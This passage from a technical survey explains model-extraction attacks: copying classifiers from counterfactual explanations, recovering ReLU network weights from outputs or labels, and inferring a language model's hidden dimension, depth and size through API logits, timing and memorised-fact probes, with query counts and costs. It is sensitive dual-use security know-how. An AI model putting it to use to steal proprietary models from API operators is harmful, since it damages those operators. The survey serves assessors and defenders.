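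How much a counterfactual reveals depends on how the service measures closeness. If it adds up the changes in dollars, the smallest change for this applicant is to cut the debt to $5,000 and leave the income alone. That answer gives one boundary point and shows that debt matters at least as much as income, but not how much more. Otto and colleagues calculate how many queries each case requires, including for "robust" counterfactuals, which lie slightly beyond the boundary so that a small change won't reverse the result. The table applies their formulas to 20 features.

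| What each answer contains | Queries for a straight boundary over 20 features |
|---|---|
| Label only, with boundary points located to one part in a million | about 400 |
| Closest counterfactual, summed changes | 21 |
| Closest counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 |
| Robust counterfactual, summed changes | 42 (21 of them for labels) |
| Robust counterfactual, straight-line distance | 2 (1 of them for a label) |

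These counts assume exact answers, and the robust ones also assume the questioner knows the safety margin. A service that rounds its suggestions, or only suggests changes people can make, reveals less per answer.

Researchers have also used counterfactuals against models without straight boundaries. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) gives a method for copying decision trees, and groups of trees that vote, so that the copy matches the original on every input. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained copies on both ordinary answers and counterfactuals. With 1,000 queries, a copy of a model trained on census records reached about 93% fidelity, according to the review *SoK* by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026). That figure doesn't show how much the counterfactuals contributed. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing the same attacker with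 and without explanations, using the same number of queries. An operator can run this comparison on its own model before switching explanations on.

Copies trained this way tend to accept people whom the original refuses. Services usually explain only refusals, so the copier gets accepted examples on the boundary and refused ones well away from it, and training normally places the copy's boundary between the two groups. *DualCF* (2022) avoids this by asking for the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gives points on both sides, but that requires a service that also explains acceptances. Dissanayake and Dutta instead changed the training so that the copy treats counterfactuals as points near the boundary, and obtained higher fidelity from explained refusals alone.

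Auditors can use the same techniques. *RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a decision system from a small, noisy set of answers and counterfactuals, without further access to the system, and then checks whether the copy treats groups of people differently.

### How a bad map shows itself

A map of the boundary can be wrong even if every label is right. Suppose the bank also refuses all applicants with incomes above $300,000 until someone has checked them by hand. Bisecting between $20,000 and $84,000 finds only the lower boundary. A refusal at $400,000 would reveal the problem, because no single straight boundary fits both it and the earlier answers. Bisection also finds only one change of label between its two starting points, even if there are three. An assessor should therefore test some inputs deep inside regions where the map shows only one label, and some along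 lines between inputs with the same label.

Redundant features cause a different problem. If applications state both monthly and yearly income, a weight of 0.1 on the yearly figure gives the same decisions as a weight of 1.2 on the monthly one, as long as the two figures agree. The estimated weights then usually change a lot from one run to the next, while the predicted decisions barely change. These estimates may still be good enough for predicting decisions, but they can't show which feature the bank uses. Submitting contradictory figures could separate the two, if the service accepts them. Services may also transform inputs before the model receives them, for example by sorting incomes into bands. Tramèr and colleagues note that this makes a line search over the model's own features impossible, although retraining a copy worked about as well as before on the straight boundaries they tested.

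Some estimates of a decision boundary are accurate only for inputs that no real user would send. The midpoint between two loan applications is a plausible application, but the midpoint between two photographs is a blur, and two emails have no obvious midpoint. Miller and colleagues also point out that documents and images can have tens or hundreds of thousands of features, and that more features require more queries. Someone who queries only random inputs may learn a boundary far from any real case.

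### Checking the map

To check a map of the boundary, an assessor compares it with the model on inputs that weren't used to build it. Tramèr and colleagues used both real examples and inputs sampled uniformly from the whole input space. They found that 10,000 uniform samples were enough for stable estimates. On models with several classes, their copies made fewer errors on the real examples, apparently because most of these examples lay far from any boundary.

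Overall agreement can therefore be high even when the boundary is misplaced. Suppose incomes at some level of debt are spread evenly from $0 to $200,000 and the map's threshold is $5,000 too high. The map still agrees with the bank on 97.5% of applications, but it is wrong on a quarter of those within $10,000 of the true threshold. The assessor should therefore report a separate figure for held-out inputs near the boundary. It also helps to report a trivial map's agreement for comparison. If the bank approves 90% of applicants, a map that approves everyone agrees with it on 90% of applications.

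When the model's answers to the same input vary, each held-out input also needs to be queried several times. If 20% of answers are wrong at random, even a perfect map of the boundary matches only about 80% of single answers, but it matches about 98% of majority labels taken from nine answers each.

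## Recovering weights from scores and boundary points

A map of the decision boundary is enough to predict a model's decisions, but it doesn't show the scores or, for a neural network, the intermediate computations. The weights are easiest to recover from a service that returns scores, because each score gives an equation that the weights must satisfy.

### Solving for the weights

The bank's score in the first example comes from z = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 3, with money in thousands of dollars. Anyone who sees the score can compute z as ln(score / (1 − score)). If the bank printed its scores, an application with no income and no debt would score 0.0474, which gives z = −3, the constant. An income of $10,000 with no debt would score 0.1192, so z is −2 and each $1,000 of income adds 0.1 to z. A debt of $10,000 with no income would score 0.0067, so z is −5 and each $1,000 of debt subtracts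 0.2.

With 20 features there are 21 unknowns, and 21 exact scores determine all of them, provided that no query is a combination of the others. Finding only the boundary from labels took about 400 queries. The scores have to be precise. If the three scores above were rounded to two decimal places, they would give weights of about 0.095 and −0.165.

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues extracted models of this type from a range of standard data sets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Two larger models on Amazon's service took 650 and 1,485 queries, or between one and three minutes. The decision trees on BigML required a different method, because a tree's confidence value doesn't change smoothly with the input. Each end point of a tree tends to have its own confidence value, so the researchers used that value to recognise which path an input had taken, then changed one feature at a time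 to see where the path changed. They copied the German credit tree this way with 1,150 queries, and a second tree with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes.

For neural networks the equations have no direct solution, so Tramèr and colleagues searched for weights that fitted the scores, much as in ordinary training. Their example network had 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknowns. The copy agreed with the original on 97.2% of random inputs with one query per unknown, and on 99.99% with five.

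A copied model can also expose the original model's training data. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable pictures of all 40 people in the original's training data. Without the copy, the reconstruction would have taken about 800,000 queries to the service.

### Folds in a ReLU network

Fitting can produce weights that match the observed scores but give different outputs from the original model on other inputs. A more exact method uses the geometry of a common kind of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each neuron in a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output, the network's output changes at a constant rate, so its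 graph consists of flat pieces joined along folds. Each fold is the set of inputs at which one neuron's sum is zero.

Here is a network with two inputs, x and y, and two neurons, A and B:

A = max(0, x + 2y − 4)

B = max(0, 3x − y − 9)

output = 2A − B + 3

A questioner who keeps y at 0 and raises x sees an output of 3 until x reaches 3. The output then falls by 3 per unit until x reaches 4, and by 1 per unit after that. So there are folds at x = 3 and x = 4. To find the weights behind a fold, the questioner measures how sharply the slope changes there:

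slope change = (output one step ahead + output one step behind − 2 × output at the fold) / step length

On a flat piece this is zero. On a fold it is proportional to how strongly the neuron's sum responds to the step. Steps of 0.1 in x, in y, and in both together give these results:

| Fold at | Slope change along x | Along y | Along both | Weights, up to scale and sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 and 2 |
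| (3, 0) | −3 | −1 | −2 | 3 and −1 |

At (4, 0), the first two changes add up when x and y move together, so the weights have the same sign. At (3, 0), they partly cancel, so the weights have opposite signs. The position of each fold then determines the bias. For example, x + 2y + b must be zero at (4, 0), so b is −4. The scale stays unknown, but it doesn't affect the network's answers.

The fold doesn't show on which side the neuron is switched on, because a neuron that computed max(0, 4 − x − 2y) would produce the same slope change in the same place. In this small network, the questioner can find out by checking the slope at x = 0, y = 0, where the output is flat. If A were on there, it would make the output fall by 2 per unit of x and by 4 per unit of y. If B were on, it would make the output rise by 3 per unit of x and fall by 1 per unit of y. Of the four on/off combinations, only "both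 off" gives a flat output. But n neurons have 2^n combinations, so a layer of 256 neurons has about 10^77.

### Layer by layer

In a deeper network, the questioner starts with the first layer, whose folds are recognisable because they give the same weights wherever the questioner measures them. After recovering that layer, the questioner can calculate its outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs to the second layer. A second-layer neuron's fold bends wherever it crosses a first-layer fold, but it is straight when plotted against the first layer's outputs.

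Recovering weights gets harder after the first layer. At any one point, roughly half the neurons in the previous layer are off, so the weights attached to them don't affect the measurement. The questioner therefore has to measure the same neuron's fold in several places and merge the partial results, as *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes. The questioner also has to determine every sign before moving to the next layer, because one wrong sign makes the calculated inputs to that layer wrong.

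Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered networks this way from their exact outputs. They called the approach cryptanalytic because it resembles attacks on ciphers, which, like neural networks, alternate secret linear steps with public non-linear ones. On a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about three parts in 100 million on any input. For most networks, though, the method had to search through the combinations of signs.

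Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed that search. They move the input in a direction that changes one neuron much more than the others in its layer. The network's output then tends to change faster on the side where the neuron is on. Because a single comparison of the two sides can be wrong, they repeat it at many points on the same fold and take the majority result. With this method, the number of queries and the computing time are polynomial, growing as some fixed power of the number of neurons rather than doubling with each extra neuron.

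### When only labels come back

All these measurements use numerical outputs. If a service returns only hard labels, the questioner usually can't tell when an input crosses a fold. The exception is where a fold meets the decision boundary, because the boundary bends there.

Suppose the two-neuron network answers "yes" when its output is positive and "no" otherwise. The boundary between the two answers runs through (3, −3) and (4, 0) with a slope of 3. At (4, 0) it crosses A's fold and bends, and its slope drops to 1/5. From the bend, the questioner can tell that some neuron's fold passes through (4, 0) but not which direction the fold runs, so they need a second bend on the same fold. This boundary has no second bend on A's fold and never reaches B's fold. Larger networks with more classes have longer boundaries, which usually cross a given fold many times.

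In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) published the first attack of this kind that aims at functional equivalence. It applied only to two-class classifiers, and they tested it on networks with at most four hidden neurons. They estimated that the computation grows as n × 2^(n² + n + k) for n neurons in k hidden layers. With one hidden layer, that is about 8 million steps for four neurons and about 10^34 for ten. Some of the networks they tested still had about 100,000 parameters because each neuron took thousands of inputs.

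*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that can handle hundreds of neurons. The researchers use bisection to locate two nearby boundary points, then follow the line through them until it leaves the boundary, which shows where the boundary bends. They then measure the boundary's direction on each side of the bend. With three inputs, the boundary is a surface, and its two flat pieces meet in a line. This line lies in the neuron's fold, which is a plane, and a second line from elsewhere on the same fold determines that plane. Two lines from different neurons will almost never lie in a common plane, so the same calculation shows which bends come from the same neuron.

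To find a neuron's sign, an attacker moves along the boundary in both directions from a bend the neuron causes and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. The distance is usually shorter on the side where the neuron is on, because its output there helps push later neurons towards switching. Being 99% sure of a sign takes about 1,000 bends if this test is right 55% of the time, but only about 100 if it is right 65% of the time.

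| Attack | Answers used | Largest network | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw outputs | 100,000 parameters, 128 hidden neurons | 3.0 million | Under an hour |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Raw outputs | 1.25 million parameters, eight hidden layers of 256 | Polynomial in the number of neurons | 30 minutes on 256 cores for the new steps |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 100,489 parameters, 4 hidden neurons | 107 million | Several hours on one core |
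| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 935,370 parameters, 832 hidden neurons | No total given | About 24 hours on 256 cores, for part of the work |

The last row is a proof of concept, not a complete attack. Carlini and colleagues calculated the boundary's directions from the network's own weights, which an outsider doesn't have, and attacked each layer as if they had recovered the earlier ones perfectly. They also left out the time needed to sort bends by neuron, which they expected to take weeks if done naively. The network classified only 52% of its test images correctly, which is normal for this design but far below better image models.

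### Is the cost really polynomial?

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that extraction takes only a polynomial number of queries. That claim assumes that a questioner can find bends for every neuron within that number, which is reasonable if neurons switch on and off fairly often. In trained networks with high accuracy, Ito and colleagues found neurons that stayed on, or stayed off, over large numbers of queries. Some of these were harder to switch in deeper layers, and the number of queries needed grew exponentially with depth.

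The attack can leave out a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output. A neuron that is always on affects every later layer, and leaving it out introduces errors that stop the attack. If it truly never switches, no number of queries will reveal its fold. Neuron B in the small example appears to be always on to someone who sees only labels, because it is on along the whole boundary.

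Earlier researchers knew about such neurons but thought they mattered little. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their network, and Carlini and colleagues called them rare. So the disagreement is mostly about how often they occur in trained networks, which may vary from one network to another.

The objection gives an operator little protection, because Ito and colleagues also found a way around it, which they call cross-layer extraction. A neuron that is always on passes its sum along unchanged, so its effect is a plain weighted sum that an attacker can work out from the folds of the next layer. This may not recover the neuron's own weights, but the copy gives the same answers as long as the neuron stays on. An almost perfect copy therefore remains feasible even when exact recovery takes exponential work or is impossible.

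Chen and colleagues' 2024 attack raises a similar but smaller problem. Carlini and colleagues describe its number of queries as polynomial, but the formula in Chen and colleagues' paper includes a factor of 2^n.

### Answers from 2026

Sorting the bends by neuron was the most obvious practical obstacle. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the slow comparison of every pair with a much simpler one. The new method estimates a weight vector from each bend, and bends from the same neuron give nearly parallel vectors. Sorting 2,000 bends this way took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the older method.

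They then attacked a digit-recognition network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, using labels alone. Recovering the second layer took 4.2 hours and 1.8 billion queries. In the third layer, they recovered 26 of the 64 neurons using 4.9 billion queries. They recovered these weights only up to sign. On the design with 935,370 parameters, they recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second, but again used inside information to find the bends.

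Their figures allow a rough estimate of what recovering that larger network would cost a real outsider. The second layer of the small network needed about 300,000 bends, at 6,000 queries per bend. Measuring the boundary's direction takes one bisection for nearly every input, so the number of queries per bend should grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. The larger network has 3,072 inputs instead of 64, so it would need about 290,000 queries per bend. Carlini and colleagues found that later layers can require millions of bends, and one million would take about 290 billion queries. At a hundredth of a cent each, Amazon's price in the earlier example with 64 features, those queries would cost $29 million.

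A better method could need far fewer queries. Carlini and colleagues usually recovered each weight to 18 bits or more, and a label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits. By the counting argument, recovering 935,370 weights to 18 bits each therefore takes at least about 5 million queries.

The next obstacle was finding the sign of each neuron's weights, which determines the side of a bend where the neuron is on. Walking along the boundary takes many queries, and an outsider can easily mistake measurement error for a bend. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) avoid the walk by reusing bends already collected. At each bend, they compare the angle between the neuron's weights and the boundary's direction on either side. The angle varies more from bend to bend on the side where the neuron is on, because its weights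 help set the boundary's direction there. With 50 bends per neuron, they got 506 of 510 signs right in layers two to five of a trained digit-recognition network, excluding neurons that were always on or always off.

Ito and colleagues combined this with cross-layer extraction to carry out what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. Carlini and colleagues had already demonstrated a complete attack, but on an artificial network whose weights didn't come from training. Ito's networks were small, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs, but this doesn't show how well they match on realistic pictures.

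The attacks also assumed that the questioner knows the network's architecture. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, drop that assumption for services that return raw outputs. They guess the width of a layer, starting from one neuron, and try to recover the next layer. If the guess is three too high, the recovered weights end in three zeros. For services that return only labels, Carlini and colleagues suggest counting how many groups the bends fall into, though Shen and colleagues know of no complete experiment that does this on a deep network.

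Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. This helps the questioner, because bends from many neurons carry information about the same few weights. Using labels alone, Chen and colleagues recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic design, in 12.7 hours with 2.1 billion queries. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed that the architecture of such layers can be read from the recovered weights. A neuron that takes input from only a five-by-five patch has zero weights everywhere else, so the pattern of zeros reveals the patch size and how far the patch moves between positions. Liu, Ma and colleagues identified the architecture of every network they tested, both from raw outputs and from labels, with only a few extra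 queries.

### How far this is from a deployed model

The 2026 papers answer the objections about sorting, signs and architecture, but mostly one at a time and on small networks. The complete label-only attack covered at most 96 hidden neurons. Even the partly simulated one covered fewer than a million parameters, while a language model can have a billion.

Numerical precision also limits the attacks. They generally assume that the network calculates with 64-bit numbers, but many deployed models use 16 bits. In the small example, the output at the fold at (3, 0) is about 3, where neighbouring numbers in the usual 16-bit format are about 0.002 apart. With a step of 0.0005, the fold changes the output by only 0.0015, so rounding can hide it. A larger step would work in this example, but in a big network it would probably cross several folds at once. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives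 this reliance on high precision as one reason the attacks do not apply to its own larger convolutional models, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

The questioner must also be able to send arbitrary numbers as inputs. Carlini and colleagues tested signs at points where each pixel lay between −5 and 5, although the network was trained on images with values from 0 to 1. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would reject most of those points. These files usually allow 256 brightness levels per pixel, so a bisection along one pixel ends after eight steps, long before it reaches the precision these attacks need. A service that accepts raw decimal numbers and returns unrounded scores from a small network is much more exposed.

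Someone with physical access to the hardware may need less information from the model's answers. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Coqueret and colleagues combined queries with electromagnetic measurements that show which neurons are active, and extended extraction to networks that are not fully connected. This matters for models that run on customers' devices.

None of these papers recovers the inner layers of a transformer, the design behind current language models. Transformers multiply input-dependent quantities together and pass some of them through softmax, so their output does not consist of flat pieces and the fold method doesn't carry over directly. Someone who can send only text also can't take the tiny steps the method needs, because text changes by whole tokens. The 2024 recovery of the final layer of OpenAI's models instead relied on the last step being a single matrix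 multiplication.

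## Estimating the size and architecture of a language model behind an API

The logits, z = Wh, reveal the hidden dimension d, which is the length of the model's internal vector h. A model may produce 100,000 logits for every prompt, but W stays the same and only the d numbers in h change, so the logits can vary in only d independent ways.

### Counting the dimensions

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, and a hidden dimension of 2. The rows of W are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C, (1, −1) for D and (−1, 2) for E. Three prompts give these logits:

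| Prompt | h | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 5 |
| 3 | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | −5 |

The questioner sees only the logits. Twice the logits of prompt 1 minus the logits of prompt 2 equals the logits of prompt 3 exactly. The logits of any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two, so the questioner can conclude that the hidden dimension is 2. If it were 4,096, it would take about 4,096 prompts before the logits of each new prompt were a combination of earlier ones.

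Slightly more than d tokens are enough to show this pattern, so tokens A, B and C would be enough in the example. Someone who has d complete sets of logits can also work out a new set from only d of its values. If a new prompt gives 3 for A and −1 for B, only one combination of the first two prompts' logits fits, and it gives 2, 4 and −5 for the other tokens. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimate that for a model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, this method reduces the number of queries needed for one full set of log probabilities from at least 20,000 to about 800.

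Log probabilities work almost as well as logits. For each prompt, the two differ by a constant, which adds at most one dimension, and subtracting the prompt's average log probability removes it. Rounding matters more, because no rounded set of logits is an exact combination of the others. The questioner therefore computes the singular values of the whole collection, which measure how far it spreads in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they drop sharply to near zero.

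In a 2024 paper on production models, Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and came within one of the true hidden dimension for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model's internal vectors vary in only 757 directions at its normal precision.

### The 2024 results

Carlini and colleagues then tried the method on OpenAI's commercial models, with the company's permission. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, at costs of $1 and $2, and OpenAI confirmed both numbers. Recovering the whole last layer cost $4 for Ada and $12 for Babbage. They also found the hidden dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, but OpenAI asked them not to publish these. They did not extract those models' last layers, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

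They recovered W multiplied by an unknown matrix, not W itself. In the five-token example, writing the logits of prompts 1 and 2 as two columns gives a matrix of the same shape as W. It equals W multiplied by a two-by-two matrix made from the internal vectors, which the questioner doesn't know. Carlini and colleagues prove that for transformers, as for simpler networks, no number of queries can remove this uncertainty completely. With their method, about a million numbers remain unknown for Ada.

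The same data also show which normalization method a model uses. Just before the last step, most language models rescale the internal vector with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's average, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed vector that hides the loss. Subtracting the average logits over all prompts cancels the fixed vector, so the count of dimensions falls by one. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop for Ada and Babbage, which both use LayerNorm, but not for models with RMSNorm.

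Finlayson and colleagues discovered the weakness independently and exploited it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. From nearly 6,000 sets of log probabilities, they estimated a hidden dimension between 4,600 and 4,650. They interpreted this as 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the count. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference. They inferred that the model probably used about 7 billion parameters per token, because most known models with that hidden dimension are about that size. The total could be much larger in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Outsiders still can't check the 4,096 estimate, because Carlini's group kept the confirmed figure private.

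Neither group considered the leak very harmful in itself. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, but worried that later work might recover more of the model. Finlayson and colleagues argued against closing the leak because customers could use it to detect unannounced changes to a model.

### What the API restrictions achieved

OpenAI responded by stopping the logit bias from affecting the log probabilities it returned. That left a slower method, in which the attacker raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then records the bias required. Finding a hidden dimension of 4,096 requires about 4,096² logits, or 16.8 million. At the rates Carlini and colleagues measured, this takes about 4.2 million queries if the API returns the top five log probabilities and 62 million if it returns none.

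Removing the logit bias was more effective. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, though they warned that developers use it to block unwanted tokens and control what a model writes. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, most commercial providers have since removed it and now return only the log probability of the token the model picks. An assessor should check the specific interface, because older versions and less popular endpoints may still offer both options.

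### Finding the hidden dimension without logit bias

That paper, from July 2026, introduces NightVision, a method for these restricted interfaces. It needs one log probability for each token the model produces, and the response time. Without a logit bias, the questioner learns a token's log probability only when the model picks that token, so in the first phase the questioner sends the same prompts repeatedly.

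The researchers used 20,000 prompts of five random characters each, drawn from Latin, Arabic, Braille, emoji and other character sets. Many tokens could plausibly follow such a string, so the model's next token varies widely. The researchers increased the variety by raising the temperature to 2, which flattens the probabilities. For one such prompt, the 100 most likely tokens had a combined probability of 68% at the normal temperature and 14% at the higher one.

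They sent each prompt up to a million times and entered the log probabilities in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. Many cells stayed empty because the model never picked that token after that prompt. They repeatedly deleted the row or column with the largest share of empty cells until none remained. The remaining table gives the hidden dimension as in the five-token example, as long as it has more than d rows and more than d columns.

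A simplified calculation shows why this takes so many queries. Suppose a model picks among 100,000 equally likely tokens, and the questioner has 5,000 prompts. After N samples from one prompt, a given token has appeared at least once with a probability of about

1 − e^(−N/100,000)

The probability that a given token has appeared at least once after each of the 5,000 prompts is the probability for one prompt raised to the power of 5,000. To expect 4,096 tokens that have appeared after every prompt, the questioner needs that probability to reach about 4.1%, which takes about 736,000 samples per prompt, or 3.7 billion in total. Deleting the worst prompts reduces the total, but real tokens aren't equally likely, which raises it.

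The resulting singular values also decline without a sudden drop, so the method looks for the sharpest bend in the curve. It then rounds the result up to a multiple of 128, since nearly all hidden dimensions are multiples of large powers of two.

The researchers tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, but were exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, while the hardest dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) had errors of 49% to 64%. Even a million samples per prompt were too few for Llama 3.1 8B. The method narrowed its search to between 1,655 and 3,077, although the true value is 4,096. An estimate from too few samples may be far too low.

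### Layers and parameters from response time

In the second phase, the questioner sends long prompts and asks for a single token in reply, so that the model spends nearly all its time reading the prompt. Each layer compares the prompt's tokens with one another, so for long prompts the time grows roughly with the square of the length:

T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

Here L is the number of layers and ℓ is the length of the prompt in tokens. The constants β and α depend on the hardware and software. The questioner estimates them by timing open models whose layer counts and hidden dimensions are public, and then solves for the target's L. If the target takes 1.5 times as long as a 32-layer model with the same hidden dimension, after subtracting α from both times, it has about 48 layers.

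A second formula gives the number of parameters, assuming that the model resembles Meta's Llama models:

P = 2Vd + L(2 + 2k + 3f)d² + (2L + 1)d

The first term counts the parameters in the two matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, where V is the vocabulary size. The second counts the main weights in each layer. In this term, k is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads in the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens, and f is the width of the layer's feed-forward part divided by d. The third term counts the parameters used for rescaling. An outsider usually has to guess k and f, and the paper's defaults are 1/4 and 3.5.

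For a model with d = 4,096, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256, the calculation is:

| Term | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token matrices | 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 | 1.05 billion |
| Layers | 32 × (2 + 0.5 + 10.5) × 4,096² | 6.98 billion |
| Rescaling | 65 × 4,096 | 0.0003 billion |
| **Total** | | **8.03 billion** |

These are the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the total matches its published size. An error in the hidden dimension affects the estimate less than the d² suggests, because timing determines only the product of L and d. A questioner who takes d to be 5,120, which is 25% too high, will estimate 25.6 layers instead of 32. The formula then gives 10.0 billion parameters, which is also 25% too high. With the correct 32 layers and the same wrong d, it would give 12.2 billion.

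When the researchers supplied the true hidden dimension, the errors in depth and parameter count averaged up to about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters. When they used NightVision's own estimate instead, the average errors were the 40%, 25% and 65% mentioned earlier. Depth estimates were more accurate with the estimated dimension than with the true one, which suggests that these averages depend heavily on which models they include. Below 3 billion parameters, the errors often exceeded 100%. The formula also did poorly on two models that accept only short prompts, and one family with a different attention design needed its own value of β.

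The timing results come from the researchers' own servers, which handled one request at a time. The method worked about equally well when the reference models ran on a different type of graphics processor from the target. But a commercial service answers many customers at once. It may also store its work on repeated prompts, as Gu and colleagues found that several do, and the faster replies would make the model look shallower than it is. An operator can also disguise response times. The NightVision paper lists varied serving environments and mixture-of-experts deployments among the conditions it has not tested for timing.

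### What the extra queries cost

NightVision needed between 10^11 and 10^12 tokens per model, with a median of about 4 × 10^11. At the $1 per million tokens assumed earlier, that median costs $400,000. That many tokens would require roughly ten billion queries, which would take about three years at 100 queries a second.

The NightVision paper estimates that its method costs 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 method, with a median of about 50. This comparison covers only the 23 model configurations for which NightVision's error was 30% or less. It also assumes that the older method queries every token in the vocabulary, although finding the hidden dimension d takes only slightly more than d tokens. For the open model OLMo 2 7B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096, the paper's ratio is about 33. At the same assumed price, NightVision would cost about $450,000 and the older method $13,600. If the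 older method used only about 4,096 tokens, it would cost about $550, and the ratio would be about 800. Removing the logit bias therefore seems to have protected the hidden dimension better than the paper's comparison suggests.

The restrictions on log probabilities don't hinder the timing phase. That phase used only 10 million tokens, which cost about $10, and using more hardly improved its results. An operator whose model's hidden dimension is public, perhaps because it fine-tuned an open model, should assume that outsiders can afford this estimate.

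### Estimates from memorised facts

Larger models tend to know more, and an API that returns only text is enough to test what a model knows. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses this to estimate a model's size. A model can often solve a puzzle by reasoning, but it can't deduce the year an obscure museum opened, so it must have stored the date to answer correctly. Storing one of about 500 plausible years takes about 9 bits, and earlier studies found that language models store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter.

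This argument alone gives almost no information about a model's size. Li's final test has 1,311 questions, and if each answer took 9 bits, all of them would fit into about 6,000 parameters. The estimate depends instead on calibration against 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Li gave these models the questions, which range from well-known facts to the work of little-cited computer scientists. The share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the model's size (R² = 0.91).

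When Li predicted each model's size from a line fitted to the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction, so for an estimate of 300 billion parameters it runs from about 100 to 900 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, the score follows the total number of parameters more closely than the number used per token.

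Ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to size because small new models now match much larger old ones at reasoning. Li tested 100 open models with known release dates and found that knowledge of obscure facts showed no clear improvement over time at a given size. This matters for an assessor because the calibration models are mostly older than the model under test.

Refusals bias the estimate downwards. A model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer, and Li found that this can lower measured accuracy by tens of percentage points. Li therefore treats the results for heavily safety-tuned models as lower bounds. Web search would bias the estimate upwards, so an assessor has to switch it off.

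### Lower bounds from famous texts

Nikolić, whose paper appeared in May 2026, tests models on texts that almost all of them have seen in training. The test takes passages of 4 to 24 words from 37 famous works, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and asks the model for the next word. With five different wordings of each request, this takes 123,000 prompts and a few million tokens per model. Nikolić condenses the results into a single index, z, and converts it into a size using a formula fitted to 19 dense models:

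size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

An index of 2 gives about 142 billion parameters. When Nikolić left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. Halving the estimate therefore gives a cautious lower bound, 71 billion in this example. Nikolić also compares the model's accuracy with that of each dense model, text by text, and takes the size of the largest dense model it clearly beats. The final bound is the higher of the two results.

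For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the lower bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the stated sizes. Nikolić reports that all 16 bounds were valid, but the 86% case is doubtful. The paper lists WizardLM-2 8x22B with a lower bound of 151 billion parameters and a true size of 176 billion, which is 8 times 22. Such models usually share some parameters between their experts, so the true size may be below 176 billion, and possibly below the bound.

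Some of the results for commercial models reflect the comparison set more than the models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all received a lower bound of 111 billion parameters, which is the size of Command A, one of the dense models in the set. Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped increasing its models' parameter counts, but equal lower bounds don't show that the models are equally large. The comparison also can't produce a bound above 405 billion, because no dense model in the set is larger.

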